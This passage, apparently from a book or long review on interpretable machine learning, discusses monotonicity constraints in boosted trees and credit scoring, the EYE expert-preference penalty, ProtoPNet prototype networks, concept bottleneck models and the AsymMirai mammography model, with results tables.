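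The search becomes impractical for networks with around a thousand units that can switch on or off. For deep networks, Liu and colleagues check two layers at a time, which can reject a network that is monotone as a whole. A network that passes the check is provably monotone over the range searched. Sartor and colleagues classify this method as soft monotonicity and say that it gives no guarantee, but that is true only of the training step. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) also relies on automated proof, using theorem provers to find violations that then guide training and prediction.

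### Monotone boosted trees

For tabular data, most analysts will encounter monotonicity in boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. Libraries such as XGBoost enforce it with a single setting. If no tree's output falls as debt rises, their sum never falls either. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which predicts how well chemicals dissolve, includes a proof of this for its temperature variables.

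The difficulty lies in keeping each tree monotone without restricting it more than necessary. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, show how a popular library, LightGBM, went too far. They imagine points on a plane whose predicted value must never fall from left to right:

1. The first split gives the left half a value of 0.3 and the right half a value of 0.6.
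2. The second divides the right half into an upper part with a value of 0.5 and a lower part with a value of 0.8.
3. The third separates a group of points at the lower left whose true value is 0.7.

A prediction of 0.7 would satisfy the constraint there, since the region directly to the right has 0.8. But LightGBM had capped every prediction on the left at 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6, when it made the first split. A quick method from Auguste and colleagues raises the cap to 0.5, the lowest value anywhere on the right. Their slower method compares only regions that lie opposite each other, so it allows the prediction of 0.7.

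On census data about income, their best method reduced the loss by as much as 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at its best point. The gain is small, but the data and the constraint were the same, so some of the worsening in predictions that seems to come from monotonicity can come from a poor algorithm for enforcing it. According to *Monotonic Constraints in LightGBM*, a practitioner's note, the library now offers both methods as options.

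### Google's case studies

Gupta and colleagues tested their look-up tables on three problems from Google's own work: deciding whether two business listings described the same business, scoring how well adverts matched searches, and deciding whether to display an element on a web page. For each problem, they compared the look-up tables with a linear model and a random forest, an unconstrained method that averages many decision trees. The last three columns give accuracy on test cases.

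| Task | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Linear model | Random forest | Monotone table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business matching | 8,000 | 7 of 9 | 66.6% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| Ad matching | 235,996 | 5 of 5 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Page rendering | 20,000 | 15 of 16 | 54.6% | 61.3% | 63.0% |

The linear model did badly at matching businesses because the clues interact. Two pizza places at one address may be different businesses if one has closed and the other has just opened. Two Starbucks cafes across the street from each other share a name but are different cafes.

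Only the business-matching test isolates the effect of the constraint. When Gupta and colleagues removed the constraint and changed nothing else, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.4%. They report the drop as statistically significant, but on 4,000 test cases it amounts to about 20 pairs of listings. The look-up table beat the forest by the widest margin on the rendering test. They suspect the constraint helped there by limiting overfitting, but other differences between a look-up table and a forest could also have contributed. Accuracies on that test are low because almost all of its cases are difficult.

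These tests are about a decade old, and Google's researchers ran them on their own method. They chose problems where the engineers expected or wanted monotonicity. The results are good evidence that a sensible constraint can be imposed with little loss of accuracy, but they don't show what happens when nobody is sure of the direction.

A fourth test, on YouTube data, had a more surprising result. The model learned to rank videos from 400 million pairs in which a user had preferred one video to the other, and its output was constrained to be increasing in all 12 inputs. The unconstrained version was about half a percentage point more accurate on held-out pairs, but the constrained version did better on measures of user engagement in live experiments.

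Gupta and colleagues attribute the problem to the sample. Users can click only on videos that the existing system has shown them, so the data contain little information about the many videos it ranks low. The unconstrained model's predictions seem to have moved in the wrong direction where data were sparse, which let it fit the denser regions slightly better. This does not lower its score in a test on more clicks, but a live system has to rank all the videos.

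### What the guarantee covers

A constraint built into a model's structure holds even for unusual inputs, where a flexible model has the least data to constrain its predictions. Constraints on several variables also combine. If two loan applicants are otherwise identical, and the first has no more debt and no more missed payments than the second, a model that is increasing in both variables can't give the first a higher risk. If the first has less debt but more missed payments, the constraints don't determine which applicant gets the higher risk.

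The guarantee also removes some perverse incentives. Liu and colleagues describe an admissions model that ranks one student above another who has a higher score and is otherwise identical. Without a constraint, an applicant might improve her chances by doing worse on a test, and a seller might get a higher valuation by reporting lower quality. Gupta and colleagues suggest also using the constraint to add an aim that is missing from the training data. For example, people may click on familiar videos even though they want fresh ones in the long run, so an engineer can require that a fresher video never ranks lower, other things being equal.

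But the direction of an effect is a small part of what a person might want to know about a model. The page-rendering table has 65,536 values, each with a clear meaning as the score for one combination of inputs. Anyone can look up a value, but nobody could hold them all in mind or say in general when the model will display something. The constraint also doesn't limit the size of an effect. When debt doubles, the predicted risk could rise by 0.1 percentage points or by 40 and still satisfy the constraint.

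A constraint on one variable also does not prevent errors in how the model uses other variables. Requiring that asthma never lower the predicted risk would have kept the misleading asthma pattern out of the pneumonia model, but someone would have had to suspect a problem with that variable first.

### Inputs that never move alone

The definition changes one variable and holds the rest fixed, but in real life variables often change together. Old cars, for example, have usually travelled a long way. A table of car prices can guarantee that a 15-year-old car with 2,000 kilometres is never priced below one of the same age with 20,000, but there are few sales of such cars to check either price against.

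A monotonicity guarantee can also be of little practical use when inputs are correlated, because it only describes what happens if the other inputs stay fixed. Suppose a risk score adds 2 points for each extra $1,000 of debt and subtracts 3 for each extra $1,000 of credit limit. The score increases with debt, as the lender required, but if a customer's debt and limit both grow by $1,000, her score falls by 1 point. If debt and limit tend to rise together in this way, predicted risk will tend to fall as real customers borrow more. A second constraint on the credit limit could prevent this, if the lender knows whether a higher limit should raise or lower the score.

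An analyst who doesn't know which direction to require may take the usual shortcut of fitting a linear model and copying the signs of its weights. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work showing that those signs can mislead when inputs are correlated.

Correlated inputs also make it difficult to measure what a constraint costs. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, starts from the fact that a model which ignores a variable is monotone in it, in both directions. A constrained search can always fall back on such a model. If *R* is the lowest error that each kind of model can reach, then

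$$0\;\le\; R_{\text{constrained}}-R_{\text{free}}\;\le\; R_{\text{variable dropped}}-R_{\text{free}}$$

So even a completely false constraint can't make the model worse than removing the variable would. This guarantee applies to the best model of each kind, and a particular training run may fall slightly short of it.

If other inputs carry the same information as a variable, removing that variable barely reduces a model's performance, so constraining it also does little harm, even if the constraint is wrong. Kriuk tested this on wildfire severity data by constraining four weather variables. He measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common severity levels equal weight. When the model also had each fire's map coordinates, the constraints lowered the score by 0.047. Without the coordinates, the same constraints lowered it by 0.347, about seven times as much.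 A small drop in performance under a monotonicity constraint may therefore show only that the model could get the same information from other inputs.

A constraint can change a model's behavior substantially even when it reduces accuracy only slightly. In the version with coordinates, when a small change in the weather noticeably affected the unconstrained model's prediction, the prediction moved in the wrong direction almost half the time.

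### When the constraint is false

Gupta and colleagues admit that one of their own constraints is not quite true. A video that many people have watched is generally a good suggestion, but at some point almost everyone interested has seen it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users click on 10%, 20%, 30% and 20% of suggestions in four equally large groups, from the least to the most popular videos. A model whose predictions can't decrease as popularity rises can't reproduce the drop at the end. If it minimises squared error, it predicts 10%, 20%, 25% and 25%. It therefore underrates the third group, overrates the fourth, and scores the two groups equally.

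The XGBoost documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* has a more extreme example. The simulated outcome generally rises with one variable but goes up and down in five waves along the way. An unconstrained model reproduces the waves. A constrained model keeps the general rise but removes the waves, even though they are real, and a person who saw only its curve would have no reason to suspect them.

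The video model still did better with its constraints in live use, so a slightly false constraint can be worth having if it prevents worse errors elsewhere. Analysts can also choose a constraint with a better-fitting shape. Gupta and colleagues point out that a look-up table with at least three values for an input can force the prediction to rise and then fall, or to fall and then rise, as a used car's value does when the car becomes a classic. If the shape is uncertain, the analyst can leave the variable unconstrained. Auguste and colleagues required predicted income to rise with age throughout their census data, which seems doubtful for people who have retired.

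Kriuk's bound holds for whichever measure of error the analyst chooses, but a measure taken over all cases can hide a serious mistake about a small group. If risk rises again for the oldest 2% of patients, a constraint that risk never rises with age will make the model underestimate the risk for all of those patients but will barely change the overall error.

### Credit scoring

Monotonicity suits lending because people agree on the direction of many effects. More missed payments should never reduce the predicted risk of default, and a higher income should never increase it. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes constraints on numerical variables such as loan amounts, debt ratios and payment history as standard practice in credit risk modelling. Koklev is an independent researcher working with public data, so this is an outsider's account of what lenders do. Software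 companies also support these constraints. DataRobot's *Constraints (monotonic)*, for example, explains how to force an XGBoost model to learn only relationships that always rise or always fall.

Koklev trained boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five public datasets, using three libraries, and measured the percentage by which the constraints lowered AUC, averaged over the libraries. He constrained a variable only where economic reasoning and earlier research supported a direction and the training data didn't contradict it. He recommends leaving age unconstrained unless the data support a direction, because default risk is often high for both the young and the old.

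| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained variables | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

For consumer loans, the constraints reduce performance very little. The German data has only 300 test cases, so the effect there could just as well be zero or a small improvement. The Polish result is worse than it looks because the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, rose by 12.9%. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities would care more about this increase than about the ranking.

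Koklev suspects that 41 constraints were too many for a dataset of that size. His second experiment suggests that some of the directions may also have been wrong. He reversed every constraint and retrained the XGBoost models. The average fall in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and for Give Me Some Credit it rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. A fall of 21.2% would take a model from an AUC of 0.85 to 0.67. For the Polish companies, the fall was only 1.6 times as large with the reversed constraints as with the intended ones. This may be because the financial ratios have no single direction of effect, or because so many of them overlap that each matters little.

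The curves in Koklev's comparison show that, in the Taiwanese data, the unconstrained model's predicted risk dipped at some points as payment delays grew longer. A customer at one of those points could have reduced her predicted risk by paying later. The monotonicity constraint removed the dips and reduced the XGBoost model's AUC by 0.8%.

*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) treats monotonicity as what makes a credit score fair. Monotonicity does ensure one kind of fairness, because an applicant can't get a worse score for a better payment record. But this guarantee only applies between applicants who match on every other variable. A model can still give a whole neighbourhood scores that are too low through an unconstrained postcode variable, even if its predictions are monotone in debt, income and missed payments.

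## Preferring variables that experts trust

A monotonicity constraint can fix the direction in which a variable moves a prediction, but the model can still use some variables and ignore others. This matters when two variables carry the same information. Suppose every patient on one hospital ward, and nobody elsewhere, takes an antibiotic that doctors know raises the risk of a bowel infection. A sparse model of infection risk needs only one of these variables, the antibiotic or the ward. The predictions are identical either way, so the training algorithm may keep the ward and drop the antibiotic, even though a doctor reading the model would expect to see the antibiotic.

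In *Learning Credible Models*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to break such ties in favour of the variables that experts trust. Rudin cites their work as an example of a light constraint.

### What makes a model credible

Wang and colleagues call an interpretable model credible if its reasons agree, at least in part, with established knowledge and it predicts no worse than other models. For linear models, they define the first condition more precisely. Within a group of correlated variables that help to predict the outcome, the variables that experts have listed as relevant should share the weight, and few or none of the others should have any. The condition doesn't constrain groups that don't help, so a model can still drop a variable that every doctor trusts.

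The second condition requires only that a credible model predict no worse than linear models trained with other penalties. Such a model could still predict less well than boosted trees, which Wang and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

### The EYE penalty

Their method is a penalty called EYE, short for "expert yielded estimates". Training minimises the loss plus a constant times

$$a+\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

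where *a* is the total absolute weight on variables outside the experts' list, and *b* is the Euclidean length of the weights on listed variables, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares.

When two variables are identical, such as the antibiotic and the ward, the predictions depend only on the sum of their weights. Suppose the weights must sum to 1 and only the antibiotic is on the list. The table compares EYE with two standard penalties: LASSO, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and ridge, which adds up their squares.

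| How the weight divides | LASSO | Ridge | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the antibiotic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half on each | 1 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| All on the ward | 1 | 1 | 2 |

LASSO's penalty is the same however the weight is divided between the two variables, so an accident of the data or the algorithm can decide which one stays in the model. Ridge splits the weight evenly and keeps both, which leads to models with many variables. EYE puts all the weight on the antibiotic because only the antibiotic is on the experts' list. If both variables were listed, the penalty would be 0.71 for an even split and 1 for putting all the weight on one, so EYE would split the weight between them.

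Wang and colleagues first considered a simpler penalty that squares the listed weights and takes absolute values of the rest, such as *b*²/2 + *a*, where *b* is the antibiotic's weight and *a* is the ward's. If the two weights must sum to 1, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the antibiotic. If they must sum to 4, it is smallest with 1 on the antibiotic and 3 on the ward, because squares grow faster than absolute values. An analyst who relaxed the penalty to let the weights grow could therefore reverse the preference without noticing. EYE avoids this because doubling every weight doubles the penalty.

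The preference is also mild. Moving a tenth of the weight from the antibiotic to the ward raises the EYE penalty only from 1 to about 1.006. If the ward carries even a little information that the antibiotic lacks, the improvement in fit can easily outweigh this increase. Wang and colleagues chose this penalty shape to limit the damage when the experts are wrong.

### Tests on patient records

The main test used 143,602 adult stays at a large US hospital. The task was to predict, day by day, which patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that about 1% of them developed. The records yielded 4,739 yes-or-no variables, and infectious-disease experts helped identify 264 of them as known risk factors. Wang and colleagues trained linear models on the first five years of data and tested them on the most recent year.

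A second test involved predicting which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. It used a public dataset of 4,000 patients, a quarter of them held back for testing. An existing severity score took the place of expert judgment. Its 15 measurements and the patient's age made up 16 of the 130 variables.

To measure agreement with the experts, Wang and colleagues ranked the variables by the size of their weights and calculated average precision. This is 1 if every listed variable ranks above every other variable. A random ranking would score about 0.06 in the infection data and 0.15 in the intensive-care data.

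| Method | Infection: AUC | Infection: agreement | Intensive care: AUC | Intensive care: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.815 | 0.671 |
| Weighted LASSO | 0.764 | 0.033 | 0.810 | 0.300 |
| LASSO | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.131 |
| Experts' variables only | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |
| EYE with a shuffled list | 0.748 | 0.031 | 0.792 | 0.589 |

Weighted LASSO also uses the experts' list, penalizing weight on other variables up to three times as heavily. On the infection data, it had slightly better AUC than EYE but almost no agreement with the experts. EYE's agreement score was 0.204, about six times as high but still far below 1. Both versions of LASSO agreed with the experts less than a random ordering would, so scoring several times higher than they did is not a demanding test.

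EYE's infection model was also much shorter than LASSO's, with about 95 variables that had more than a negligible weight, compared with nearly 700. That is still too many for a doctor to work out a prediction by hand, even though they might recognise many of the variables.

### When the list is wrong

Wang and colleagues then shuffled the list, so that EYE preferred variables picked at random. In the infection data, AUC barely changed and agreement fell to 0.031. They took this as confirmation that a poor list doesn't badly bias the method, since the data had outweighed it.

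The intensive-care result is less convincing, because agreement with the shuffled choices was 0.589, not far below the 0.671 for the real ones. (The paper doesn't specify which list these runs were scored against, but its explanation makes sense only if it was the shuffled one.) Wang and colleagues suspect that so many of the variables were correlated that a random selection could also predict well. This is plausible because the dataset contained the highest, lowest and average value of most measurements over two days, plus the most abnormal value from the first day, so many variables were nearly duplicates.

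If that is right, a high agreement score mostly shows that the penalty worked as intended, and is poor evidence that the experts chose well. With the wrong list, AUC in this dataset was also 0.031 lower than plain LASSO's. Some of that gap may be chance, because there were only 1,000 test patients, but it fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that performance doesn't suffer when the expert is wrong.

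In the simulations behind that conclusion, the simulated expert listed variables without regard to how much their group mattered, and EYE's average AUC of 0.900 matched the best of the other methods. But the simulations favored EYE, because the variables listed within each group were always the ones that truly had an effect. Real experts can also pick the wrong variable from a correlated group, where the data are least able to correct them.

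### Preference or exclusion

An analyst could instead delete every variable that isn't on the list. In the infection study, doing so reduced AUC from 0.753 to 0.598. The experts' list probably omitted less predictive information than this drop suggests. Only about ten of the 264 variables in the fitted model had more than a negligible weight, which suggests that the training settings kept the model from using most of the list. In intensive care, AUC fell less, from 0.815 to 0.754.

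Few hospitals can pay doctors to review thousands of variables, so recent work has tried using language models instead. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, 2026) tested language models that chose which variables to keep from their names and summary statistics. Across three classification tasks, the 30% of variables chosen by a 7-billion-parameter model gave an average AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.909 for all the variables. Statistical methods restricted to about a third of the variables generally did better than this model. A 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.878 but kept twice as many variables. Newer models might choose better, but a classifier cannot use a variable removed by mistake, whether an expert or a language model removed it.

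Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, turn the language model's opinion into a preference instead. The language model rates each variable from 1 to 5, and the prior probability that variable *j* belongs in a linear model is

$$\theta_j = s\,\frac{w_j^{\eta}}{\text{average of } w^{\eta}}$$

where $w_j$ is the rating, *s* sets how many variables the analyst expects to matter, and η sets how far to trust the ratings. With η = 2, a variable rated 4 starts out 16 times as likely to be included as one rated 1. With η = 0, the ratings have no effect. The method learns η from the data and starts with a 50% probability that it is zero, so the data can switch the preference off altogether.

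In simulations with 1,000 variables, of which 20 mattered, random ratings barely changed the error, while good ratings cut it to about a quarter in the smallest samples. LLM-Lasso, an earlier method that also tries to learn how far to trust the ratings, was less robust, and its error reached 1.64 times that of plain LASSO when the ratings were middling. So the data may not overrule a mistaken preference even when the method allows it, and partly correct ratings seem especially likely to mislead the procedure.

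Exclusion is still the better tool when the reason for excluding a variable isn't about prediction. If a court decides that sex should play no part in a bail decision, a penalty that discourages its use isn't enough. Excluding a variable from a table is easy because its column can be deleted. It is harder to exclude a concept from a language model that reads clinical notes, where no single input corresponds to that concept. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a system that suppresses chosen concepts inside such a model. A separate calculation then estimates how much each remaining concept contributed to a prediction. That estimate is an approximation made after training, so like other post-hoc explanations, it may not match what the model actually computed.

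### Carrying the preference into neural networks

All the models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2018 were linear. No expert can say which pixels in a photograph are important, so a neural network for photographs needs a different kind of list. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022), from the same University of Michigan group, used concepts such as the colour of a bird's beak. One network estimates the concepts from the picture, and another extracts any other features that help. The final step takes a weighted sum of both sets, and EYE favours the concepts.

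The test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with stronger visual noise added for some kinds of bird, as if they were harder to photograph. The noise then works as a shortcut, a clue that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere.

| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and other features, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
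| Concepts and other features, EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The last two rows differ only in the penalty, so the penalty accounts for the 5.5-percentage-point difference between them once the shortcut is gone. In this experiment, preferring the variables that experts trust produced a model that held up better when conditions changed. That model also outperformed one restricted to the concepts. However, the experiment favoured the method, because the noise depended on the bird's concepts and added no information beyond them.

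Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested EYE under less favourable conditions. They proved that it doesn't guarantee any reduction in a model's reliance on a shortcut. In their simulations, EYE worked in a linear model when the shortcut was correlated only with listed variables. When the shortcut was also correlated with true causes missing from the list, EYE increased the model's dependence on it, because the penalty treats all unlisted variables alike, whether they are true causes or shortcuts. In a network with several layers, EYE failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with listed variables, perhaps because later layers can undo the effect of a penalty on the first layer. The only method that kept working was given nearly correct estimates of each variable's causal effect, which an analyst would rarely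 have.

Other researchers steer the whole network toward evidence that experts trust. *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) describes a network for a blood cancer, trained with a penalty for departing from a small model that uses only two established risk factors, age and LDH (an enzyme measured in blood tests). The penalty moved both factors up the network's importance ranking with little or no loss of accuracy. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) similarly trained networks to focus on clinically meaningful parts of medical images, with comparable accuracy.

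Anyone can check the preference in a linear model by reading the weights, but in these networks the evidence that the preference took effect comes from post-hoc explanations. Training a network to produce better-looking explanations is risky if the explanations don't match the network's calculations.

### What agreement with experts is worth

EYE and the agreement score both depend only on the size of a weight, not its sign, so a model would count as equally credible whether antibiotics raised or lowered the risk of infection. Doctors would surely list asthma as a danger for pneumonia patients, but EYE would not correct the misleading negative weight that asthma received in the pneumonia data.

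Experts may also disagree. For *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014), three experts each estimated the probability that each variable belonged in a model, and one of them leaned strongly towards including or excluding almost every variable. The midpoint of such opinions can be 0.5, which is also the probability someone with no opinion would give. EYE accepts only a yes or a no for each variable, so someone has to settle the disagreement before training starts.

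Wang and colleagues argue that doctors are less likely to trust and adopt a model whose reasons conflict with what they know. That seems likely, but they didn't test it on doctors. If it is true, it is also worrying, because doctors may trust a model more just because it matches what they learned at medical school. The antibiotic model and the ward model make the same predictions, so a doctor is right to trust the antibiotic model more only if it will stay accurate for longer, for instance because the hospital might move those patients to another ward.

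The familiar variable can also be the wrong one. Suppose the antibiotic is harmless and the infections come from a contaminated bathroom on the ward. EYE would put all the weight on the antibiotic, and nobody would think to inspect the bathroom. LASSO might have kept the ward as a variable. Experts also tend to leave out some useful signs. In a real example from Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, a model trained on chest X-rays learned that a "saber-sheath" trachea, an abnormally shaped windpipe, helps to identify flare-ups of chronic obstructive lung disease. Earlier research supports this sign, but most clinicians asked to list useful signs would mention overinflated lungs and miss it.

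Wang and colleagues reply that EYE can reveal disagreement between the data and the expert. If listed variables end up with little weight, someone should ask why. An unlisted variable that adds information can also earn weight, which would be impossible under strict exclusion. This is a good argument for the infection data, where there was almost no agreement with the shuffled list. But in the intensive care data, a random list looked almost as well supported as the real one, so the agreement score would not have revealed that the list was wrong.

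Fitting the model again without the list is a better check. In the intensive-care data, the shuffled list's lower AUC would have been a reason for suspicion. Even this check can't separate the antibiotic from the ward, since both models would predict equally well. The hospital would need records of patients who took the antibiotic on another ward, or who stayed on that ward without it.

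## Interpretable neural networks for images and language

Keeping only a few inputs makes a tabular model easier to read, but it doesn't help with photographs. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a bird, with three colour values per pixel, gives a neural network 150,528 numbers. If a sparsity penalty cut these to five, those five values would describe a different part of the scene whenever the bird moved slightly. Words carry more meaning than pixels, and a short list of them may be enough to sort spam. But the meaning of "charge" depends on whether the text is about batteries or a court case, and the effect of "not" depends on the words around it, so a reader who knows which words a model used still knows little about how it combined them.

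Researchers therefore constrain the steps in between. The network can process the raw data freely, but it must then express the result in units a person can inspect, such as parts of known pictures or named concepts, and calculate its answer from those units in a simple way. The processing that produces those units usually stays opaque.

### Comparing parts of pictures

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. Rudin was one of the researchers. They used the same collection of 200 bird species as the shortcut experiment in the previous section. The network classifies a photograph in four steps:

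1. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one region.
2. The network compares every cell with its prototypes, of which there are ten for each species. A prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of one training photograph, such as the head of a particular woodpecker.
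3. For each prototype, the network keeps the score of the most similar cell.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results to give every species a total. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

The similarity score in the second step is

$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

where *d* is the distance between the two lists of numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores only 0.7.

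In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a head prototype for its species, and the wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype. If both weights are 1, the two matches add about 10.9 to that species' total. A clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a difference that favours the correct species.

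Training has three stages. Chen and colleagues first adjust the convolutional network and the prototypes together, with penalties that pull each photograph's closest cell towards a prototype of its own species and push its cells away from the prototypes of others. They then replace every prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. Without this replacement, a prototype would be a list of numbers with no corresponding picture. Finally, they adjust the weights, with a penalty that drives those on other species' prototypes towards zero. This makes the model less likely to classify a bird as a finch mainly because it doesn't look like a crow.

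A person can look at each pair of patches, read the scores and weights, and check the sum. Nobody is likely to examine all 2,000 prototypes, but the ten for the predicted species and the ten for the closest alternative would fit on a page. These comparisons are more informative than a map of the image regions the network used, because they also show what each region resembled. However, the convolutional network that produces the lists of numbers is as hard to follow as any other, so a person can't tell why two patches count as similar.

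*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, lists three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final calculation is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but whether a match to a prototype is meaningful depends on what the network has learned.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six existing networks and compared each version with the standard network it came from. These are the accuracies on photographs cropped around the bird:

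| Underlying network | Standard version | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

The constraint raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. The best constrained network was about two points less accurate than the best unconstrained one. Adding the totals from three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a leading black box. However, this compares three networks with one, and the combined model has 30 prototypes per species to inspect instead of ten. On uncropped photographs, three ProtoPNets together reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best competing network.

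### What counts as similar

A match between patches explains something only if the model's similarity scores agree with what people see as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet can score patches as similar when they look different to people, and as different when they look similar.

In one experiment, they started with photographs that the network classified correctly and in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. They then searched for changes to the pixels, of at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, that would move the match to a clearly wrong place. The altered photographs looked the same to people, and the network still named the right species. But in one example, the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received in the original photograph.

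Such changes don't happen by accident, so this experiment matters mainly if someone has a reason to tamper with the pictures. In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues imitated a difference that might arise without tampering, when pictures come from different sources. They saved the photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files and trained new networks on the mixture. Compressed test photographs of those species matched the prototypes strongly, but the scores dropped sharply for uncompressed versions of the same photographs, and accuracy fell too. The networks had evidently learned to use the faint marks of compression as a clue to the species. A person shown the matching patches would see two similar heads and have no reason to suspect that compression had affected the match.

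The same thing could happen with medical scans. If one hospital has an older scanner and sicker patients, a network could match scans by the scanner's noise while displaying two similar-looking tumours. People easily notice when a network matches a bird's head to its stomach, but few could spot an equally bad match between two patches of lung.

Hoffmann and colleagues accept that the prototype matches usually make sense, and researchers already knew that small changes and compression can disrupt neural networks of all kinds. Their examples show that the failures are possible but not how common they are. They also found that training on altered pictures makes ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) responds to the opacity of the prototypes by adding a method that explains them after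 training. This may help a person work out what a match depends on, but it is a post-hoc explanation of the part that the design left opaque, so someone would also have to check its fidelity.

### Predicting named concepts first

Unlike ProtoPNet, which uses pictures, a concept bottleneck model uses named concepts. One part of the network estimates how strongly each concept on a list is present, and another predicts the answer from those estimates alone. The concepts-only bird classifier in the previous section had this form. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, credit the design to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues. The model needs training data in which every case has a label for each concept and for the answer, and the training loss penalises errors in both.

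If the second part is linear, a person can check and correct it like a scoring system. Suppose a model for knee X-rays estimates 0.9 for "bone spur" and 0.2 for "narrowed joint", with weights of 2 and 3. The severity score is 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. A radiologist who sees that the joint is clearly narrowed could change 0.2 to 1, which would raise the score to 4.8.

However, an estimate can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes something about gender. Changing the variable would still change the answer by exactly the amount its weight implies, but a reader would attribute the whole effect to sport.

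Leakage is possible because the estimates are usually numbers between 0 and 1 rather than a plain yes or no, and training for the right answer can shift them so that they encode extra information. In the knee model, the "bone spur" estimate might be 0.90 for most men and 0.94 for most women with the same X-ray findings. No radiologist would notice the difference, but the next part of the model could use it. Correcting the estimate to 1 would also be less safe than it looks, because it would erase any extra information the number encoded.

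To prevent this, Koh and colleagues trained the two parts separately and gave the second part the true concept labels, so that it never learned to use extra information in the estimates. This can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Another remedy is to give the missing information a separate channel, with a penalty that discourages it from duplicating the named concepts. The reader can't understand that channel, but at least knows that the model uses more than the named concepts.

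### Replacing a black box for breast-cancer risk

Mirai is a neural network that predicts from a screening mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within one to five years. Its developers trained it on images from 56,786 patients, and it later predicted well at seven hospitals on three continents. Donnelly, Moffett, Rudin and colleagues (2024) built an interpretable alternative, *AsymMirai*.

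They first edited mammograms so that each woman's left and right breasts were mirror images. Mirai then predicted a low risk every time, even for women whose original images showed lesions that needed attention. A high risk score therefore requires a difference between the two sides.

AsymMirai predicts risk from those differences alone. A screening examination includes two views of each breast. For each view, AsymMirai processes the left and right images with the same convolutional network as Mirai, measures how much the outputs differ at each location, and keeps the largest difference. The risk score is the average of the differences kept from the two views, and a radiologist sees a box around the location of each one. Mirai instead passes the outputs to a transformer, a far more flexible kind of network, whose calculation nobody has been able to summarise this way.

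| Years ahead | Patients | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 10,523 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 6,807 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

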